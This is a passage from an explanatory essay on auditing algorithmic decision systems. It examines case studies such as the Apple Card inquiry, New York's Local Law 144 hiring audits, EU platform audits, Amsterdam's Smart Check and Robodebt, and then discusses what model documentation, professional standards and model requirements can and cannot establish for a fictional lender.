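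Whether the adjustment is fair depends on how people came to have different credit histories. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that spouses who thought of their finances as shared often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. It also acknowledged that lawful credit factors can reflect the effects of past discrimination. The inquiry tested compliance with existing law, and the regulator called for stronger laws.

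An outside reader can't repeat the analysis. The published report doesn't list the factors in the regression, give the size of any remaining difference or its margin of error, or state how large a difference would have counted as a violation. It also doesn't explain how the investigators determined applicants' sex, which US card issuers may not ask for. The data cover only about three months of applications from one state.

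The model's opacity had little effect on the main conclusion, because the investigators could compare applicants' records with the bank's decisions. It mattered more to customers, who were left confused even though the bank could explain individual decisions when its regulator asked. The regulator criticised the bank for poor transparency and customer service. The bank had already raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' within days of the complaints, and had dropped a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal.

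### New York's hiring audits and the figure they require

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) takes a different approach, which is to make employers publish a figure. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's rules define the figure as follows:

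impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

A disparity can look small as a gap in percentage points but large as a ratio. The lender's approval rates of 65% and 61% differ by 4 points and give a ratio of 0.94. A hiring tool that selects 5% of men and 3% of women has a gap of 2 points, but its ratio is 0.6.

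When a tool produces a score instead of a selection, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if men have the 20 highest scores, an employer who interviews the top 20 will interview only men.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 under Local Law 144 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. An auditor can therefore report the ratio without concluding whether it is acceptable.

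Any pass mark would be hard to apply to small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing unreliable figures but leaves those applicants with no figure.

### Who published, and what the audits contained

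*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early test of whether employers were obeying the law. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent notices by email or put the audit somewhere hard to find. Many could have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and reach opposite conclusions about whether they needed an audit, and an outsider couldn't check either one. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where an outsider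 can't tell whether a missing audit or notice breaks the law.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Nearly all the ratios in the audits they found were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations, some of which were vendors of the tools. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had an audit they could find. Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, and all of those low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

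About 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1 for at least one group, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the rules let auditors pool records from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how many of the applicants, if any, had applied to the employer that posted the audit. Another 16% used test data. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results didn't measure how the tool treats anyone.

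Missing information about race and sex caused even more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several this was true of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that everyone in the unknown category belonged to the group in question:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

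highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

The city's example has 250 people in the unknown category. If they were all women, the selection rate for women could be from 39% to 56%, and the impact ratio from 0.81 to 1.17. For Native Americans, with 18 selected out of 41, the ratio could be from 0.12 to 1.78.

By this method, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. The published ratios might still be right, but readers can't rely on a ratio of 0.85 when the auditor doesn't know the race or sex of half the applicants.

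Some of the companies involved drew much stronger conclusions than this evidence allows. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

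The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

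The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. The agency could ask the city's technology office for help with technical questions but seldom did.

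The companies in this check came from researchers' lists of published audits. The check therefore shows that the agency missed faults in public documents, but it can't show how many employers should have commissioned an audit and didn't. The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is a weak defence because its complaint line wasn't working.

Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells these audits, report that the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. The agency promised better reviews of audits, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, so the largest gap in the evidence may remain.

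The agency has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's main areas of scrutiny. Connecticut and Illinois have taken different approaches from the city's. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut's new law requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools from October 2027 but doesn't require bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test, but the law doesn't specify how. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory.

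### Reasonable assurance over online platforms

The European Union goes further than New York by requiring a formal opinion. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach reasonable rather than limited assurance on each obligation. Their conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

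The auditors have much better access than those in New York. A platform has to provide internal documents, data, access to its algorithms and test environments, and staff who can explain how everything works. It must not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

But the criteria depend heavily on the platform. The European Commission expects auditors to start from the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor doubts the benchmark itself, the conclusion is "positive with comments". For example, if users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations easily, one platform might define "easily" as one tap and another as five, and both could get a positive conclusion. A reader would have to study the comments to learn that the platforms had met different standards.

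Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) begins with management's statement of which obligations it had met between August 2023 and May 2024, followed by the accountants' assurance report. ISAE 3000 engagements usually divide the work this way.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They focused on rules for recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, and on limits to advertising that targets children or uses sensitive personal data. The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, which gives them five main ways to gather evidence: inspect documents, settings and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, question people, get confirmation from outsiders, or repeat a procedure themselves.

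Solarova and colleagues found that auditors had approached the same obligations inconsistently and with little technical depth. This is partly because the law leaves important terms undefined, including "plain and intelligible language", so platforms and auditors supply their own meanings. Yoo, citing this study and a 2025 critique by Holznagel, similarly says of the early audits that a formal report can be weak when its criteria and tests are underspecified.

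The critics also argue that the auditors' methods suit stable systems such as accounting controls. An approval step in a payments system will probably work tomorrow if it works today, but a recommender system responds to each user and changes constantly. One study that Solarova and colleagues cite found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that each video came with a clear explanation would have passed this feature, even though these explanations were false.

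They propose that auditors simulate users and observe how the system responds. For example, an auditor could check a feed that is supposed to ignore personal profiles by giving two accounts very different viewing histories, switching both to that feed and comparing what they show. But the results of such tests can depend on how long each session lasts and how the auditor sets up the accounts. A platform that recognised the test accounts could also treat them differently, as in the manipulation problem discussed earlier.

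Solarova and colleagues largely blame traditional auditing, which seems only partly fair. ISAE 3000 lets practitioners carry out procedures themselves, and the EU rules give them access to test environments. An auditor could therefore run simulated users without a new standard or law. Clearer criteria are harder to get because somebody has to decide what a platform must achieve. The critics also accept that very detailed standards could become rigid as platforms change.

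The auditors' independence is also a concern because the companies they audit select and pay them. That is true of most financial audits too, but financial auditors usually have more settled criteria to point to when they disagree with a client.

### A readable welfare model in Amsterdam

Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam developed to help decide which welfare applications officials should investigate before paying, failed for reasons that better explanations would not have fixed. The city wanted to avoid the secrecy and discrimination of earlier Dutch fraud-detection systems. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. Anyone with access to the model can plot each contribution and see how it affects the score.

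The city also documented its choices, asked outside experts to review the model and consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project. In 2025 journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project. The city had given them unusually good access, including versions of the model and test results.

One important criterion was whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The model didn't use nationality as an input, but when the city tested an early version on past cases, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more when fitting the model. The gap shrank in their tests, and the city went ahead with a pilot on new applications in 2023.

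In the pilot, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city ended the project.

The audit work succeeded in that it produced evidence that persuaded the city to stop. But the earlier tests had given the wrong impression of how the model would treat new applicants. The developers could read every contribution to the score and see what the model would do with a given application, but they couldn't foresee the problem this way because they didn't know which applications would arrive.

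The reason the direction of the bias changed is less clear. New applicants may have differed from those in the old records, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. Random variation could also have contributed, since a pilot contains relatively few wrongly flagged people in each group. The labels are another source of doubt. Whether an application was labelled as deserving investigation depended partly on what caseworkers looked for, so the past cases weren't a neutral record of who had made a mistake.

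### Robodebt and a rule that anyone could check

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule much simpler than any of these models. From 2015 the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it asked recipients to explain the difference. If they didn't provide enough evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

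But Australian law calculated these benefits from a person's income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while receiving benefits, then stopped claiming and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The student's annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would claim A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, from a student who owed nothing.

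The calculation is accurate only for people whose earnings were steady over the period. Many welfare recipients have casual or seasonal jobs, and people often claim benefits because their income has fallen, so the calculation was least reliable for many of the people it was most likely to affect.

A Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry with powers to demand documents and question witnesses, reported on the scheme in 2023. It found that the government had no legal basis for raising debts from averaged income alone. The law required evidence of what a person had earned in the relevant fortnights, which an annual average couldn't provide. The scheme also left recipients to disprove a debt, sometimes by finding payslips from years earlier.

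The Commission's most important evidence included the legislation, official correspondence and legal advice, and it didn't need to interpret a complicated model. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. Documents and witnesses also helped to show why officials had gone ahead anyway, which nobody could have learned from the averaging rule.

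An earlier review by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, was much more favourable. The 2017 review criticised how the scheme treated people but accepted that its debts were accurate given the information the department had. This qualification obscured the main problem, which was that the department often lacked the fortnightly income figures it needed. The Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's legal basis.

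As with the lender's old scorecard, confirming that the software followed the rule would not have shown that the rule was sound. A practitioner could have reproduced every debt calculation and still approved an unlawful scheme. For many debts, nobody could tell how much the person owed without payslips or bank records for the fortnights in question.

### What limited each conclusion

| Case | Evidence that carried the conclusion | Main limit |
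|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Records of nearly 400,000 applications, checked against fair lending law | No published tolerance or list of adjustments |
| Local Law 144 | Employers' published ratios, and the Comptroller's checks on enforcement | Missing records of applicants' race and sex, and of which employers use the tools |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms' documents and controls, with little testing of behaviour | Criteria that platforms largely set themselves, made worse by opacity |
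| Smart Check | Results from new applications in a live pilot | No reliable record of which applications deserved investigation |
| Robodebt | Legislation, legal advice and official correspondence | Missing records of fortnightly income |

Opacity seriously hindered only the platform audits, and even there auditors could have learned more by testing how the systems behaved. Missing records caused problems with both opaque and readable systems. Auditors with full access to a hiring tool's weights still couldn't learn the race of an applicant who had declined to state it, and they couldn't learn what somebody earned in a particular fortnight by reading Robodebt's formula.

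Without criteria, an auditor can collect excellent evidence and still have nothing to judge it against. Even if New York City required complete demographic data, auditors could not say whether a ratio of 0.75 was acceptable under Local Law 144. The lender is in a better position because its claim includes both a measure and a limit. Its weakest point is probably its record of applicants' gender, which the auditor should examine before the network.

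## What can documentation prove, and what can it not?

To support a claim about next year, the auditor needs a reason to expect the network to keep behaving as it has. An obvious place to look is the lender's file on how it built and tested the network.

### Why auditors fall back on records

The case for relying on such a file has four steps:

1. The claim covers more cases than anyone can check.
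2. Nobody can read the network's reasons from its weights and so work out how it will treat the unchecked cases.
3. The auditor therefore turns to evidence of how people built, tested, approved and changed the network.
4. The auditor judges whether that evidence is enough.

The Financial Reporting Council's *AI in audit* (2025), which covers AI tools that audit firms use in their own work, gives an example in which staff check everything a language model produces against the sources it cites. The firm may then need to document less about the model, though documentation matters more as the output gets harder to check.

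The old scorecard also reaches the third step, but in a different way. It uses four yes-or-no facts, so there are only 16 kinds of applicant, and an auditor could check every possible decision in a few minutes. But the only support for the points themselves is repayment data and whatever the lender wrote down about why it chose them.

The argument is weakest in its last two steps. A lack of other evidence doesn't make the records sufficient. Under the FRC's text of ISAE 3000, practitioners may not use professional judgement to justify a decision that the facts or evidence don't otherwise support. A practitioner can use judgement to weigh the evidence in the lender's file, but not to make up for evidence that is missing from it.

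### What a record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test report with a date and version number | The lender ran this test on this version and got this result | How the network treats cases outside the test |
| Comparison with other models | The lender rejected an alternative for a stated reason | Whether the reason was a good one, or the real one |
| Dated list of known limits | The lender knew about a weakness by that date | Weaknesses that nobody found |
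| Data, code, settings and random seed | Another expert can repeat the work | Whether the work was worth repeating |
| Change log | Who authorised each change in the log | Changes that nobody logged |

Most of the middle column concerns what people knew, decided or ignored. Records are good evidence of these things, which is why official correspondence from 2014 mattered so much to the Robodebt inquiry. They are much weaker evidence of what a model will output for the next applicant.

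A file also cannot prove that it is complete. Suppose a network that breaks the 5-point limit has a 5% chance of passing the lender's test by luck. If the lender trains 20 such networks and tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The test report for a network that passed would be accurate. But an auditor who saw only that report would treat the pass as strong evidence, even though the lender was more likely than not to get a passing network by luck.

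Auditors can leave some discarded work out of their own files. The FRC lets a team that has run an AI tool several times decide whether to document every run or only the last. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners needn't keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, though they must explain how they dealt with any information that contradicts their conclusion on a significant matter. These rules sensibly keep clutter out of audit files, but they would be bad rules for a model file, because the number of failed attempts affects how much evidence a success provides.

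### A file for the scorecard

In a scorecard's file, the most important entry is the reason for each rule and threshold. The lender's might look like this, with invented repayment figures:

| Rule | Reason on file | Evidence from past loans |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points for three years at the same address | None found. The credit committee's minutes give only the number. | None. The lender has never made a loan to anyone with less than three years. |
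| 25 points for owning a home | Staff thought owners were easier to trace. | Among borrowers earning over £30,000, 4% of owners and 7% of tenants defaulted. |
| 20 points for earning over £30,000 | This was about the average applicant's income in 2012. Nobody has updated it. | Among owners, 4% of those above the line and 6% of those below it defaulted. |
| Minus 15 points for a missed payment | One missed payment should rule out anyone who doesn't meet all three conditions above. | Among borrowers who met all three, 9% with a missed payment and 4% without one defaulted. |
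| 50 points to get the loan | Any two of the first three conditions should be enough. | No loans below 50 points to compare with. |

The last reason exposes a mistake. A homeowner who earns over £30,000 meets two of the three conditions but gets only 45 points. Nobody can reach 50 without three years at one address, so that condition is in effect mandatory. An auditor who recalculated past decisions would find that the lender had applied its rules perfectly. The auditor would need the recorded reason to see that the rules don't do what the committee wanted, and that income should have been worth 25 points.

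The veto also explains the gap in the first row. The lender has never lent to people who moved recently, so it has no repayment records of its own to test the rule against.

"None found" is an acceptable entry when no reason can be found. People may be tempted to invent a plausible reason years later, so each reason should carry a date and a name, and any reconstructed reason should be labelled as reconstructed. ISAE 3000 similarly requires changes to a finished audit file to be recorded with who made them, when and why.

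If the lender had tuned the points by computer, the reason for each number would be that the search stopped there. The file should then give the starting scorecard, the random seed, the number of tries, the measure used to guide the search, and the results from several other starting points. If ten searches produce ten very different scorecards with similar losses, a reader knows not to take any particular number seriously.

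### A file for the network

The Financial Reporting Council's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) describes an insurer that considers using a neural network to estimate its claims reserves. In addition to its usual procedures, the insurer records the seeds for every random process so that a reviewer can reproduce those processes. It tests the network on separate data, documents any open-source code, and records its reasons for the network's structure and settings. The International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) has a longer list of items to document, including weaknesses in the data, the people who made and authorised each change, the triggers for a review, and sample inputs with their outputs.

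Applied to the lender, again with invented details, these suggestions might produce the following file:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides personal loans of up to £15,000. Not for business loans. |
| Version | Version 1.0, live from 1 January 2025. Digital fingerprints of the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, and the cut-off rule. |
| Data | 40,000 loans made under the scorecard, so every borrower had at least three years at one address. |
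| Inputs | A reason for each of the 50 inputs and for each one left out. Occupation stays because removing it raised expected losses by 4% and narrowed the gap by only 0.2 points. |
| Alternatives | A corrected scorecard and a weighted-sum model. The network had the lowest expected losses. One committee member preferred the weighted sum, and her reasons are attached. |
| Training | Seeds, settings and results for all 20 networks trained. Of the equally accurate ones, the lender chose the one with the smallest gap, 2.1 points. |
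| Cut-off | 0.5. At 0.45 expected losses exceeded the board's limit. At 0.55 the gap was 6 points. |
| Test on new applicants | Gap of 3.5 points with a margin of 2.5, so the test did not establish a gap below 5. |
| Known limits | 14 October 2024: no repayment records for anyone who moved in the past three years. Loans to such people are capped at £3,000 until there are some. |
| Approval | Head of credit risk, 2 December 2024, on condition that the lender monitors the gap. |
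| Monitoring | Gap over the past 12 months, recalculated monthly. Above 4.5 points, the lender goes back to the scorecard. |
| Changes | Reason, author, authoriser, tests repeated, and how to undo the change. |

The network was trained only on people the scorecard had approved. Those people had not moved recently, so the network's scores for recent movers are extrapolations. A one-line description of the training data reveals this, whereas the weights and an overall accuracy figure would not.

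People may also change a threshold when they write down the reason for it. One control suggested earlier was to suspend the network if the monthly gap passed 4 points. About 500 men and 333 women apply in a typical month, so chance alone can move one month's gap by nearly 7 points in either direction. A network with an underlying gap of 4 points would exceed that threshold about every other month, and staff would soon ignore it. The 12-month gap varies much less and covers the same period as the lender's claim.

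The file is short because it describes a small, fictional lender. A reader could dispute almost every line in it, which is a fair test of whether a file is useful. A statement like "The model underwent rigorous validation" fails that test because it is too vague to dispute.

### What professional standards ask for

Professional standards and guidance deal with both the auditor's record of the audit and the modeller's record of the model, which are easy to confuse.

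ISAE 3000 requires the auditor's file to be detailed enough for an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job to understand the procedures, the evidence, and the significant judgements behind the conclusion. This newcomer must be able to follow the reasoning but need not agree with it. The auditor decides how much detail to include, and the FRC's text accepts that the newcomer may have to ask the original team about the finer points. The rule doesn't require the lender to keep good records, but poor records leave the auditor with less evidence.

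The FRC's guidance on AI tools also expects an audit firm to keep a central record of how it developed and tested a tool, and an audit team to record which version it used, what it put in and what it did with the results. If the tool comes from a vendor, the firm may be unable to get the full development history and may choose to rely on someone else's independent assurance. That can be reasonable, but whoever provides that assurance then faces the original problem.

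In the FRC's worked example, a firm builds a tool to flag unusual accounting entries, and needs considerable judgement to set the score above which staff must investigate. Staff find that the flagged entries are correct, but that some similar entries the tool did not flag have the wrong descriptions. They discover these errors by following up the flagged entries and asking why the tool flagged them, and documentation about the tool would not have revealed the errors.

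The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued a practice aid in October 2026 that covers both clients' AI and auditors' own tools. Umesh (2026) writes in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* that the aid explains how the quality, completeness and relevance of data affect an AI system's reliability, and that auditors should consider whether their team needs specialists. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, adds that auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. The aid is for audits of financial statements, so it would apply to the lender's network only indirectly, for example if the lender used the network's scores to estimate loan losses. The auditor still has to decide how serious the risks are and what to do about them.

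A 2025 paper by the AICPA and CPA Canada is closer to the lender's situation because it is about assurance over AI itself. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the paper argues that black-box models limit people's understanding of how AI reaches decisions, and that the resulting risks create demand for independent assurance. CPA Canada's press release for the paper, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), describes accountants as "uniquely positioned" to help. Both bodies represent accountants who would sell this service, and demand for assurance doesn't show that anyone can supply it.

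The UK actuarial standard TAS 100 requires actuaries to understand their models and to use ones that are fit for purpose, with enough controls and testing for users to rely on the results. Under the FRC's guidance, actuaries can gain this understanding indirectly, through tools that explain a model's outputs. An actuary who still can't understand a model after using such tools may be unable to comply with the standard and may want to reconsider using the model. This is about as close as any of these documents comes to an instruction not to use a black box, and the FRC describes its guidance as "persuasive not prescriptive".

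The same guidance gives a good example of a recorded choice. An actuary at a motor insurer compares the existing pricing model, which is readable and based on weighted sums, with four models that are more complex. The existing model is the least accurate of the five. The actuary recommends the second least accurate because it is as easy to explain as the existing model and relies less on explanation tools, which have their own limitations.

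Another actuary could accept every ranking and still prefer a model that was more accurate and, with those tools, just as explainable. The rankings also depend partly on whether the model's behaviour "seems reasonable" to the actuary. The record can't show that the choice was right, but it lets the committee approving the model see what would be given up by choosing it.

The US standard on actuarial models, ASOP No. 56, leaves how much to document to the actuary's professional judgement. Its benchmark is that another qualified actuary could assess whether the work is reasonable.

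The International Actuarial Association states that its papers are not standards. Its *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) treats the choice of fairness measure as often a business decision and warns that some models may be inappropriate where users need a high level of explanation. It doesn't specify which models or what level of explanation counts as high.

That paper also shows why filling in a checklist isn't enough. It defines equalized odds, a fairness measure, as equal rates of true positives and false negatives across groups. For the lender, these are the shares of future defaulters it refuses and wrongly approves. The two always add up to 100%, so the second condition adds nothing to the first. The usual definition compares false positive rates instead of false negative rates. The model in the earlier table of fairness measures has equal false negative rates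 but different false positive rates, so it would pass the paper's version but fail the usual one.

The paper also lists the AUC score, the 0.5-to-1 scale used in the gender-guessing study, as a measure of explainability. AUC measures how well a model ranks people but doesn't explain the ranking. A lender could fill in both entries exactly as suggested and have a file that looked complete but lacked both answers.

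### How complete real files are

Companies seldom publish their internal model files, so most evidence of the files' quality is indirect. *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work* (Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson, 2023) draws on a survey of 104 people, mainly UK actuaries, and 20 interviews. Most participants said their organisations hadn't changed their formal governance for machine learning, though they often adapted it informally. A few organisations required more thorough documentation and more senior approval.

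In the survey, reproducibility was often a low priority, and people disagreed about what it meant. This is worrying because repeatability is one of the few things a file can demonstrate. The survey is three years old and predates the FRC's guidance on models, so practice may have improved.

Published documentation has gaps too. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards, which are short summaries that developers post alongside their models on the website Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections on limitations and evaluation, which an auditor would want most, were among those they most often left empty. Many of these models are hobby projects, though, and a regulated lender's documentation should be more complete.

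### When a good process produces a bad model

Even a complete and honest file might describe a careful process that produced a bad model, as happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check.

The value of a good process depends on how often it catches bad models. Suppose 20 of every 100 networks have a serious fault, and the lender's review rejects half of the faulty ones and none of the others. It approves 90 networks, of which 10 are faulty, so approval lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 11%. If the review caught 90% of the faulty networks, the chance would fall to about 2%, but the signed approval form would look the same.

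An auditor can estimate how often reviewers catch faults by secretly giving them networks with known problems, such as a hidden proxy for gender or an altered cut-off, and counting how many they reject. If they reject all of ten planted networks, the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 26% of such faults. That bound is loose, and real faults may be subtler than planted ones, but the test provides evidence about whether the review works, which a signature can't.

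### When the lender writes its own records

The lender also has a stake in what its file contains. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, but they must still consider whether the information is reliable. They must also ask the lender for a written statement that it has handed over everything relevant. The statement makes a deliberate omission riskier for the signer but doesn't reveal it.

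The best reply is to repeat the work. The easiest check is to rerun a recorded test on the stored network, which should give the same decisions apart from a few differences due to rounding. The practitioner can also retrain the network from the recorded data, settings and seed, and should then compare individual decisions, since equally accurate networks can disagree about many of them.

A tougher check is to have an outside expert build a working copy of the network from the file, without help from the lender's staff. Every question the expert has to ask points to a missing entry. This tests whether the file contains enough to repeat the result, but it can't prove that the lender left nothing out.

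Cryptography can tie the file to the network. A hash function turns a computer file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one. The procedure would be simple:

1. On the day it approves the network, the lender calculates a fingerprint of the weights, the code and the cut-off rule, and sends it to the auditor.
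2. The lender puts the same fingerprint on every test report.
3. Months later, the auditor calculates the fingerprint of the live system and compares it with the original.

A match shows that the live files are the ones the lender approved and that they existed by that date. It doesn't show that the test reports are true, or that the live system sends every application through those files. The check on 300 live decisions described earlier is still useful for checking the latter.

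Fingerprints can also make it harder to hide failed attempts. If the lender must log each training run before seeing the result, and each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, the lender can't later delete an entry without breaking the chain. But the log won't include a run that someone does on a laptop and doesn't record. This is probably the hardest problem with self-written records, and the best defence is still for the auditor to measure the gap again on new applicants.

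### When auditors disagree

Two competent practitioners could read the same file and reach different conclusions. ISAE 3000 requires criteria that give reasonably consistent results, but it has no similar requirement that different practitioners agree on whether the same evidence is sufficient. The test of a judgement in the FRC's text is whether the practitioner applied the principles competently and whether the judgement fitted the facts known at the time, so two opposite judgements could both pass.

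Independent experts help if someone defines what each should examine. In the FRC's claims-reserving example, the actuary arranges separate reviews by specialists in reserving and machine learning, and agrees the scope with each. The reserving specialist might spot an absurd estimate that the machine-learning specialist would accept, and the machine-learning specialist might spot test data that had leaked into training. Such reviewers may be hard to find, since Davies and colleagues reported a shortage of actuaries with the skills to review machine-learning work.

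A structured assurance argument can show where the disagreement lies. Safety engineers have long used these arguments for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and attaches the evidence and the known doubts to each. For the claim that next year's approval rates will differ by less than 5 points, it might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
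|---|---|---|
| The tested network is the one that will make the decisions | Matching fingerprints and 300 matching live decisions | The lender may retrain it during the year |
| Next year's applicants will resemble this year's | A stable mix of applicants for three years | The lender plans to advertise to students |
| The network's gap for such applicants is below 5 points | A gap of 4 points in 2025 | The margin is 1.9 points, so the underlying gap could be above 5 |
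| If the gap grows, the lender will correct it in time | Monthly monitoring, with the scorecard as a fallback | Nobody has measured the scorecard's gap on current applicants |

One practitioner might worry about the students while another doesn't, and a reader can see where they disagree. The method still requires judgement, and a lender that writes its own argument can leave out an awkward row. A second person should therefore look for ways the main claim could be false even if every row is true.

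The argument doesn't yet support a positive opinion, however good the lender's paperwork is. The third row doesn't establish what it needs to, so the claim depends on the lender's ability to correct a growing gap. The lender doesn't know whether its fallback scorecard would narrow that gap or widen it. The scorecard refuses everyone who has moved in the past three years, which could easily affect men and women differently. An auditor can check its effect on the gap in an afternoon by running this year's applications through it.

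## Which features of a model could guidelines reasonably require?

So far the auditor has had to work with whatever the lender chose to build, log and keep. A regulator or professional body could require certain features in advance so that the evidence exists when an auditor needs it, but a badly chosen requirement adds paperwork without making anyone safer.

### Four tests of a requirement

A reasonable requirement should pass all of these tests:

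1. An outsider can check whether a model meets it, and two competent checkers would usually agree.
2. It bears on a real harm, such as an unjustified refusal.
3. A competent developer can meet it with methods that already exist.
4. Its cost is in proportion to what is at stake.

A rule that the network must have fewer than 200 units is easy to check but protects nobody. A rule that the model must never refuse anyone who would have repaid addresses a real harm, but no developer could comply with it. A rule that a loan officer must decide every application from scratch might pass the first three tests, but it would cost as much as having no model.

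Nine features seem worth considering:

| Feature | How an outsider checks it | Harm it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, identifiable version with reproducible results | Compare fingerprints and rerun past decisions | The lender tests one model and uses another | Small differences due to rounding |
| Stated purpose and input range, with referral to a person outside it | Find out-of-range applicants in the log and see who decided | Confident scores for people unlike any past borrower | Staff time |
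| Declared error and group-outcome measures, with tolerances | Recalculate them from the records | Errors and gaps that nobody notices | Missing outcomes and missing gender records |
| Monotonic behaviour | Inspect the model's structure or run a proof | Applicants lose out because their finances improved | Some inputs have no agreed direction |
| Reasons for individual decisions | Rerun the application with the stated change | Refusals that nobody can contest | Misleading explanation tools |
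| Simpler benchmark model | Run both models on the same applicants | Needless complexity | A lender can choose a weak rival |
| Decision log | Match entries to applicants' letters | Decisions that nobody can reconstruct | Privacy |
| Triggers for re-testing | Compare the dates of changes and tests | Old results that no longer describe the model | Choosing the trigger |
| Access for auditors | Try to use it | Dependence on the lender's word | Trade secrets |

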